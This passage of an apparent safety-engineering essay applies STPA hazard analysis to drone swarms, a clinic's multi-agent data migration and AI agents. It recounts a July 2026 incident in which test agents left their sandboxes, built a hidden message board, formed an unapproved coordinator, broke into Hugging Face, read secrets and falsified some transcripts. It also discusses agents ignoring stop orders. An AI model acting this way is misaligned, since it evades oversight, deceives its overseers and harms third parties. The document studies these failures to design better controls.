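| S-1 | Not provided | The coordinating agent does not provide Delegate Task when no worker is checking the new records | HS-4 | The coordinating agent counts a crashed worker as still at work |
| S-2 | Provided | The coordinating agent provides Delegate Task when the task lies outside the job | HS-3 | Text in a patient's record reads like an instruction |
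| S-3 | Provided | The operator provides Delegate Task when the task has no permitted solution | HS-3, HS-4 | Nobody checked that the necessary files exist |
| S-4 | Order | The coordinating agent provides Delegate Task for erasing the old records before a worker has checked the new ones | HS-2 | A worker reports "done" after copying, and the coordinating agent takes this to include the check |
| S-5 | Duration | The coordinating agent continues providing Delegate Task after the operator has ended the job | HS-3 | A summary of earlier messages leaves out the operator's order |
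| S-6 | Not provided | The operator does not provide Grant Access when a worker needs it to complete a half-moved record | HS-2, HS-4 | The request is waiting behind routine ones |
| S-7 | Provided | The operator provides Grant Access when the worker's task does not require it | HS-1 | All workers share one password |
| S-8 | Early | The operator provides Grant Access for erasing records before the check of the new ones is complete | HS-1 | The operator grants every permission at the start |
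| S-9 | Not provided | A worker does not provide Erase when the old server is about to leave the clinic with records on it | HS-1 | The worker has no information about the server's removal |
| S-10 | Provided | A worker provides Erase when the records do not belong to the job | HS-2, HS-3 | Two folders have similar names |
| S-11 | Early | A worker provides Erase before anyone has checked the new copy | HS-2 | The worker takes a finished transfer for a complete one |
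| S-12 | Duration | A worker continues providing Erase after reaching records that doctors have changed since the copy | HS-2 | The worker's list of records is an hour old |
| S-13 | Not provided | The operator does not provide Stop when agents are acting outside the job | HS-3 | The alert reports unusual traffic but not its purpose |
| S-14 | Provided | The operator provides Stop when a record that a doctor needs is half moved | HS-2, HS-4 | The display shows the agents but not the state of the records |
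| S-15 | Late | The operator provides Stop after agents have begun to act outside the job | HS-3 | Several people have to agree first |
| S-16 | Duration | The operator stops providing Stop before anyone has closed the route by which agents left the job | HS-3 | Responders repaired the damage without finding its cause |
| S-17 | Not provided | The operator does not provide Revoke Access when a worker's task no longer requires the access | HS-1 | No list shows which worker has which access |
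| S-18 | Provided | The operator provides Revoke Access when only that worker can complete a half-moved record | HS-2, HS-4 | The operator takes a slow worker for an idle one |
| S-19 | Late | The operator provides Revoke Access after an agent has used its access to create further accounts | HS-1 | No alert appears until the server fails |

S-13 and S-14 conflict if agents go outside the job while a record is half moved. The drones had the same conflict over Abort, but the clinic has a better solution. Software can keep the complete old record until the new one has passed its check, so a halt at any moment leaves one good copy. Halting software also carries no risk of a falling aircraft, so designers can make Stop safe at nearly all times.

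### What STPA studies of AI systems have modelled

Doshi and colleagues studied a single agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works correctly, but passing one tool's output to another causes the harm.

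The study adapts STPA instead of following it step by step. Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, ask what each values, turn those values into losses and derive requirements from the losses. They don't work through the guide words, but their two main rules correspond to two of them. The agent must not send an email containing details that should be kept from its recipient ("provided"), and it must notify every attendee after it changes an event ("not provided").

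They want a program outside the agent to enforce these rules by intercepting each tool call. The program would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones, and refer doubtful ones to the user. The user would see few enough requests to limit automation bias. The tools would have to label the data, for example as "private", for the program to do this.

Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic, whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. The researchers had not yet built the intercepting program, so the check supports the logic of the rules but not the accuracy of the labels. An appointment wrongly labelled "public" would still reach the user's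 colleagues.

Barrett and colleagues modelled a more general arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system. They compiled a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts. One row concerns the choice between letting the system run and using a kill switch. In this scenario, the system has goals that its designers did not intend, and it complies with commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues list this under commands that are "not provided" or have the wrong duration.

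That row mixes an unsafe control action with a loss scenario. If the operator never uses the switch because the system appears to behave well, the operator needs better feedback. If the operator uses it and the system carries on, the designers need a switch that works without the system's cooperation. Barrett and colleagues also demonstrated their table on paper rather than on a running system, for an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare it with other methods, and they excluded interactions between several agents.

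The most detailed of these analyses is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which models a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Its three controllers are the company's safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. The analysts found 22 unsafe control actions for seven commands, including these:

- The engineer does not change the agent's permissions when they exceed the task.
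- The safety staff shut down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.
- The agent writes code after the engineer has told it to stop.

None of the 22 is a duration fault. The analysts treated a change of permissions as a single act, so permissions that last too long appear under "not provided".

The researchers used a language model to help write about 250 loss scenarios, which they grouped into 35 types. In some, a shutdown works only if the agent cooperates. In others, an old login still works after permissions change, or programs the agent started keep running after it stops. The researchers built their model of the system from public documents and had no operational data to test it. In a separate analysis of the same documents, they found that the documents named an official who could expand the use of an AI model but nobody who could pause or restrict it. They note that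 a company may have given someone that power without saying so publicly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

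The design had no coordinating agent. Each agent was to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI's staff controlled the commands to stop the agents and to grant or revoke access.

| Date | What happened | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no order to stop. | S-13 |
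| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the test is not required. | S-13 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised server offline and revokes the agents' credentials, nine days after agents gained administrator rights there. | S-19 |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents reach the internet again early on 8 July. | S-16 |
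| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face while the tests continue. | S-13 |
| 19 July | An alert appears at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin to stop the test at 17:37. | S-15 |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the model's whole family shut down, then finds and stops one more version on 29 July. | S-13 |

The delay on 19 July lasted five hours and 34 minutes. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account in OpenAI's own systems; the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

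S-16 is the least clear-cut match. Before the tests resumed, OpenAI had removed the agents' shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. The agents then found one that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The responders could not have blocked that flaw in advance, but they could have waited to restart the tests until they knew why agents in separate sandboxes had been working together.

Some of the necessary feedback did not reach the people who needed it. The staff who investigated on 27 June had already connected the activity to agents passing messages. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have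 triggered an earlier response.

Other feedback was missing. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning that its models write out before acting, but mainly in internal coding work, not in research tests. According to OpenAI's own reconstruction, which METR did not examine, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The clearest warning came from the victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the two investigations four days later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere.

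OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that ends a test when nobody responds. An hour would be a large improvement on 19 July, but it is still a long time for such a group. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, an average of more than 500 an hour.

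### The message board as a missing path

The agents communicated through a server they were allowed to fetch software packages from. They discovered that one agent could leave text there for others to find. A diagram of the intended design would show an arrow from each agent to this server and none between agents.

About 1,200 agents used the main board, according to METR, and about 700 took part in the attack. A group of 1,200 contains 719,400 pairs, so an analyst can't examine each possible conversation. It is easier to check, for each tool that more than one agent can use, whether anything one agent does there is visible to another. If it is, that tool alone connects all the agents that can use it.

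The board also changed who commanded whom. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. OpenAI's staff had neither appointed it nor learned that it existed. The agents also developed signals among themselves, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

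Many of the agents had an impossible task, as in S-3. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as seeking solutions to the tasks from Hugging Face, whereas METR concludes that they mainly sought to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The entries for OpenAI's staff are the same under either account, because the staff needed to stop the agents in both cases.

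METR's findings are also limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

The clinic's hazards do not yet cover agents that communicate when they should not. They gain an entry, and so does the catalogue:

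- HS-5: Agents that should work separately exchange information [LS-1].

**S-20: The operator does not provide Stop when agents that should work separately are exchanging messages [HS-5].**

S-20 would have given the on-call staff a reason to stop the test on 27 June without proof of harm outside the company. It applies only to agents that should be separate, because other groups of agents need to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official tool.

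None of the three STPA studies would have led an analyst directly to this entry. Doshi and colleagues studied one agent, Barrett and colleagues excluded groups, and the coding-agent study assumed that the company's design limited communication between copies of a model. Methods for analysing combinations of controllers would have helped only after someone had drawn the communication path between agents.

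### Orders that an agent has to interpret

Many remedies for the drone swarm also work for software. Access can expire at a set time, as the permission to attack can. The operator can approve an exact list of records to erase, and the tool can refuse any other list. An agent can also be set to halt when it stops receiving a regular renewal signal.

The Stop command is harder to carry over from drones to software agents. A drone's program gives Return one fixed meaning, but a language-model agent has to interpret the word "stop" alongside everything else it has read, including the original order to finish the job. It may end only the current step and go on to the next. The analysis of the coding agent lists a learned tendency to complete tasks as one reason the agent might ignore an order to stop. Agents on long jobs also summarize their earlier messages, and the summary may omit that order.

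Another weakness of the clinic's design is that the operator's Stop command reaches the worker agents only through the coordinating agent. The designers should split Stop into two commands. The operator would use Request Stop to ask the agents to finish the current record and halt. Cut Off would go to the computers that run the agents. It must end the agents' programs and any programs they have started, and block their network access, regardless of how the agents respond.

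If an agent has misunderstood its task, the operator can revoke its permission to erase, send Request Stop, and use Cut Off if the agent is still running after, say, 30 seconds. If agents are deliberately acting outside the job, the operator should use Cut Off at once, even if that leaves a record half-moved, because Request Stop would give them 30 seconds' notice.

Even Cut Off requires a complete list of what to cut. OpenAI did not find the last version of the model family until 29 July, and it is now developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or test. Revoking access has a similar weakness, because closing an account is not enough if its user has already obtained the means to open another. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

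### Process models that nobody can read off

Engineers could look up the Mars lander's process model in its software, but a language model has no such record. The assumptions it acts on depend on its training and the text in its context, so an analyst can state what information an agent needs but can't check a specification to see whether the agent represents it.

The agents in the July incident acted on a false process model. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the answers the test required. They did not rely on it because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Investigators later learned of this assumption from the agents' written reasoning.

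Written reasoning is therefore valuable feedback, but an operator can't rely on it alone. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the final logs that reach its scorers and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. The safer design takes its main feedback from logs that the tools write and the agents cannot change. For the same reason, the rule against S-11 belongs in the tool, which can refuse Erase until the check is complete, whether or not the worker's information is correct.

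### Aims that the operator did not set

A fleet controller may apply a bad rule, but it does not look for ways around its rules. Software agents may do so if their training rewarded it. OpenAI found that, in one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack, the model tried to probe systems outside the task more often as training went on. Some of those attempts had earned it a reward.

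Persistent searching weakens safeguards that would be adequate against accidents. Suppose each attempt to leave a sandbox has a chance of 1 in 10,000. One agent that tries once is a small risk. If 1,200 agents each try ten times, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and a shared message board then makes the discovery available to all of them. The calculation treats the attempts as independent. Agents that learn from one another's failures would probably do better.

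STPA diagrams the commands sent to such agents but does not assume that they will obey, since its fourth step asks why a recipient might not carry out a correct command. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have long applied STPA to organisations, whose members can also deceive their managers or pursue their own aims. The operator's entries in the catalogue apply whatever the agents' aims, since S-13 is unsafe whether an agent has left the job by mistake or deliberately.

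The reply is right about the method, but that does not make the agents controllable. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may differ from people in speed and in the scale on which they can deceive. Designers can use STPA to record "the agent works around the restriction" as a loss scenario, but not to determine how likely this is or which restriction would hold. Barrett and colleagues argue that the analysis is still useful if no effective control structure is possible, because it can show designers that they should not build the system. The clinic can make a smaller version of that decision by letting agents copy and check the records and having a member of staff erase the old ones.

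## How well STPA finds unsafe commands

The clinic can sensibly decide which commands to leave to a person only if its analysts have found the dangerous ones. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found, plus many more that often involved software or no failure. They say that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. They also say STPA took much less time and fewer resources. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and the only evidence they refer readers to is presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

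### Fault trees and failure modes

The older methods include fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which work in opposite directions. In FTA, analysts start from a hazard, such as an attack on the wrong object, and work down to the events that could combine to cause it. Suppose a wrong attack requires both a fault in the identification equipment and a frozen supervisor display. If each occurs in 1 mission in 100 and the two are independent, the estimated rate is one wrong attack in 10,000 missions.

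An FMEA team starts by listing the ways each part can fail, then scores every failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, so a camera fault with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, and engineers deal with the highest numbers first. Analysts can include human errors and software faults in either method, but neither prompts them to look for a harmful command in a system whose parts all work.

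### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students knew something about software in machines but little about safety analysis. Each group analysed an automatic train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS, using a different method each time. The students had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to find safety requirements for the software.

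| Average per method | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

STPA produced more requirements than the other two methods but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

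The experiment therefore supports the claim that STPA finds more, but not that it takes less time. Per minute, the STPA groups still found about 10 per cent more than the FMEA groups and 45 per cent more than the FTA groups. The STPA groups averaged 116 minutes, close to the two-hour limit, so some may have stopped because time ran out. Experienced analysts might be faster, and a real project might recover the extra time by avoiding late redesign, which a classroom exercise cannot measure.

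The stronger claim, that STPA finds everything the older methods find, remains untested. The three methods' shares of the requirements add up to exactly 100 per cent. The researchers seem likely to have counted duplicates separately, in which case the overlap is unknown. If they didn't, no two methods found the same requirement, and STPA missed more than half of the total. The comparison also rests on only nine group reports, three for each method, and a method that finds more requirements does not necessarily find more important ones.

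### Comparisons on real designs

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions fail. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, called practical experience with STPA very positive so far.

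Sulaman, Beer and colleagues report the clearest contrary result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They compared FMEA and STPA analyses of the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. This could happen if an FMEA team counts a wrong command from working software as a "failure". If so, the benefit of switching to STPA would depend on how a team already uses FMEA.

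Some analysts combine methods. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They used SHARD, the guide-word method for software, to find technical and procedural faults, and STPA to examine unsafe commands that arise when people use the robot. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state rather than from broken parts. The study does not show which method is better, because the analysts used them for different purposes. A similar division makes sense for the drone swarm, with FMEA for batteries and radios, whose failure rates engineers can measure, and STPA for the commands.

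### Where practitioners get stuck

*Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain*, a 2024 Boeing presentation by flight-test engineers, reports that the engineers saw value in STPA and had little trouble with losses, hazards and the control structure, but found writing the unsafe control actions "grueling" every time. They did not know where to start, struggled to agree, took so long that people lost interest, and could not tell whether they had finished.

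Some of the disagreement was about categories. In a stall test, the pilot slows the aircraft until the wings lose lift, then recovers. If the pilot changes an input before the stall is complete, one engineer may say the recovery began too early and another that the manoeuvre stopped too soon. Both are right, and recording the action under both categories would take less effort than arguing over which to use.

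The engineers solved this with a timing diagram, an idea they took from a 2023 workshop with Thomas. They divide a test into phases and draw a bar for each command, showing when the controller should give it. For each bar, they ask what happens if the command starts too early or too late, and what happens if it stops too soon or lasts too long. A small program turns the answers into full sentences, and the engineers then assign hazards and delete unnecessary entries. Their table for a stall test has 34 entries for just four kinds of pilot input.

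Boeing's engineers reported more consistent results, less time in meetings and a "sense of completeness", but gave no measurements. The diagram does give the analyst a point at which to stop, when both ends of every bar have an entry or a reason for having none, but only for the sequence of events it shows. In the swarm, the bar for Return would cover the time when the command is safe, so a late replacement drone would require another diagram, perhaps one with no bar. Boeing's engineers similarly warn that normal and abnormal operation may need separate diagrams.

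Lack of training can also explain poor results. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) presents an audit of a disappointing project whose team used STPA's terms but skipped most of the activities required by J3307, a standard for the method. The team had no formal training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviews. The presentation recommends two to five days of teaching and a facilitator for the first project. The advice is reasonable, but if supporters blame every poor result on poor execution, no result can count against STPA. A fair trial would have to define proper execution in advance. Newcomers may also struggle to learn STPA from examples, since Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, found that real-world examples and practical guidance were still scarce.

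### Four places to look for a cause

Practitioners made a similar complaint about the fourth step, in which they look for causes. The search for unsafe commands worked well, they told Thomas, but the search for scenarios felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, therefore sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem arises. For entry P-9, an attack on an unauthorised object, they are:

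| Where the problem arises | Scenario for P-9 |
|---|---|
| Controller | The fleet controller has correct information that the object is not an authorised target, but gives Engage anyway |
| Feedback | The information reaching the fleet controller does not show that the object is unauthorised |
| Path of the command | The fleet controller does not give Engage, but the drone receives it, for example from an enemy who imitates the signal |
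| Controlled equipment | The drone receives no Engage command, but releases its weapon anyway |

For each scenario, analysts ask what could cause it, with or without a failure. Designers look for broad solutions before the analysts fill in the details, while the control structure is still easy to change. The drone catalogue has 39 entries for single commands, which would give 156 scenarios at four per entry. In one of Thomas's examples, experts needed less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for a scenario of the first class. At 15 minutes each, all 156 would take 39 hours.

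Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to show what the classes add. When its software cut the engines, the leg sensors correctly showed no contact with the ground, so the scenario belongs to the first class. An analyst who asks why the software would cut the engines despite correct readings can find the missing rule, which is to require a current touchdown signal as well as a stored one. The stored value came from an earlier false signal, so an analyst might also find the flaw through the feedback class. Because the flaw was already known, the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

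Thomas reports that in every application, the new procedure found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. Most of the 14 applications he lists involved him or MIT. He acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that its effect on analysis time is unclear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also organises its scenarios around Thomas's four questions. This shows that others can use the questions, but not that the questions helped them find more scenarios.

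### Automated search

Software can do part of the analysis. On Boeing's slide, one hazard is linked to loss L4, although the slide lists only three losses. A program could catch this error immediately, but finding an unsafe command requires a model of how the system behaves.

*FASR*, a paper from May 2026, presents a tool that searches such a model. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), users first describe critical parts of their system in SysML, a diagram language for engineers. The tool translates this description into TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from state to state. Another program then analyses robustness, meaning how far the system's behaviour can depart from what its designers expected before it breaks a safety rule. The code in CMU SEI's *FASR* repository compares a safe sequence of events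 with an unsafe one and turns the difference into an unsafe control action.

In the safe sequence for the drone handover, drone 7 reports that it is watching the road, and then drone 3 drops the task. If the model also allows drone 3 to drop the task first, comparing the two sequences would yield entry T-11, a command given out of order.

The paper describes this identification as "complete", which can only mean complete for the model, its safety rules and the departures the tool considers. As with the context table for Engage, if a variable is missing from the model, the tool misses every danger that depends on it. *FSTPA-I*, an earlier formal version of this step, makes this dependence explicit by requiring the engineer to supply the variables and their values, the timing properties of the commands, and the safety constraints.

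FASR's developers tried it on an aircraft's brake controller and asked nine people with varied backgrounds to use it. Most found it useful for identifying unsafe control actions and suggested improvements. These responses are encouraging for a drafting aid, but they do not show how many dangers it would miss in a swarm.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can draft an analysis from a written description, without a formal model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them to help complete analyses and track their parts. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue that such a tool needs its own hazard analysis, because it may invent a safety standard or write a rule too vague to test.

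Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and guide word. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. This stops the model from skipping a guide word, but it can still overlook a context that makes a command unsafe. The swarm's original five commands would have 20 slots, but the catalogue already has 38 entries for them. The slot "Fleet controller, provided, Engage" covers three entries: the wrong object, an inaccurate position and people nearby. If the tool put only one entry in each slot, it could fill them all and still miss the danger to bystanders.

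Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to this kind of tool and derived 29 principles from the result, such as keeping a log of every request to the language model. They then tested several things:

- When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered 26 of the 29 principles and a weaker pair 15.
- On 20 adversarial prompts, adding the 21 principles that govern the tool's written analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not.
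- An earlier jump to full coverage of the principles disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed conditions.

The tool's instructions already contained the principles, which makes the recovery test look circular. However, Tetteh and colleagues found that the tool raised the most hazards specific to AI tools when it had no such instructions, so the models were not simply repeating the principles. The paper's four main findings don't cover how many known dangers in a real system the tool would miss. A language model is therefore best used to propose entries for a trained analyst to check. To limit automation bias, the analyst should write some entries before seeing the model's list.

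### Which entries to fix first

Designers cannot fix 39 problems at once, and a worst-case method does not show which to fix first. Sorting the problems by the worst possible loss would not help, because all five of the swarm's hazards can lead to harm to people, so all 39 would rank equally.

Leveson and Thomas distrust rankings based on probability because software and people don't fail at random the way worn parts do. They cite aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ranking based on such estimates could put a serious danger near the bottom.

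But designers with limited time will set priorities anyway, and an explicit ranking is easier to challenge than an informal one. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a ranking procedure and includes a case study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from the car industry, to assign risk measures to unsafe control actions.

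To rank the swarm's entries, designers could start with how often each context arises in simulated missions and whether a later command can still prevent harm. A drone that receives Return too late (T-4) may still be able to land on open ground, but nothing can undo an attack after a late Abort (T-3), so T-3 should come first if both are equally common. Estimates also need ranges. If one context arises in anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 missions, and another in 1 in 100, designers can't tell which is more common. They can fix low-ranked entries later, but shouldn't delete them.

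### A swarm that reorganises itself

Analysts write the catalogue for a particular control structure, but the swarm may change that structure in flight. Two fleet controllers can divide twelve drones between them in 4,096 ways. Adding a third controller raises that number to 531,441, far too many to analyse one by one.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) applies STPA to systems that change themselves while running. For the swarm, an analyst could treat each reorganisation as a command. If a coordinator can move drones between fleet controllers, the analyst adds Transfer Drone to the control structure and applies the four guide words. One unsafe control action would be that the coordinator provides Transfer Drone when the receiving fleet controller has no link to the drone. The designers can also write rules that hold for every arrangement,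 such as "each drone obeys exactly one fleet controller". Software can check this rule without a separate analysis of all 531,441 arrangements.

This works only for kinds of change that the designers foresaw. Thomas distinguishes responsibilities that are fixed in the design, selected during operation, or developed by the controller itself. The last kind is the most difficult. For example, a list of permitted transfers would not have included the coordinating agent that emerged in the July 2026 incident. Designers could have drones reject commands from any source outside the approved structure. That would block orders from an unapproved drone, but it would not stop a drone from changing its behaviour because of a neighbour's report. *RL-STPA* (2026) holds that when a controller learns its rules by trial and error, analysts must also reinterpret the steps of STPA, which otherwise correspond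 to parts that engineers designed.

### From a list of dangers to a safe design

Even with a correct STPA catalogue of unsafe commands, designers need other evidence that the swarm's design prevents those commands. They could record P-10, the attack on an object that may leave the aim area, and still build a fleet controller that never checks the age of its data.

Formal methods can provide some of that evidence. Petzold and von Hanxleden's temporal formulas, for example, let a program check a model of the controller against each rule. Because a controller that never acts would satisfy every prohibition, *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* adds desired control actions, which represent the system's goals. Checking the model doesn't verify the controller's code, which may behave differently.

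Tests can check the code itself, and *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) derives test cases from STPA results. The catalogue is especially useful for testing rare contexts. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet controller gives a wrong command in fewer than 1 in 1,000 occurrences of a context. If the context arises once in 100 missions, they would need about 300,000 ordinary missions to get those trials. Testers who know the context from the catalogue can create it in every mission and need only about 3,000.

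Most of those trials would have to be simulated. Simulation can also reveal patterns that nobody listed, such as eleven drones converging on one bridge. Canny (2026), in *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA*, recommends it for finding loss scenarios, though he works for a vendor of such software and his helicopter example is fictional. A simulation can miss scenarios that depend on details it leaves out. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) combines simulation with formal logic to look for loss scenarios, but ignores delays between observations and actions. A swarm simulated without those delays would never attack the place where a truck had been 18 seconds earlier.

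A run-time monitor checks commands during the mission and can catch some of what testing missed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* examines such a system, in which safeguards surround a neural network. In the swarm, a monitor could block Engage whenever the track is older than the limit. It would need its own source of position data, because otherwise one wrong report could cause errors in both the fleet controller and the monitor. Blocking Engage could also leave the convoy undefended, so the analyst has to apply the four guide words to the monitor's commands too.

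The monitor should also check the assumptions behind the limits. If a vehicle drives faster than the top speed the designers assumed, an observation that passes the age check may already be too old. The monitor should then block new attacks that rely on that limit and warn the convoy that it may have to stop.
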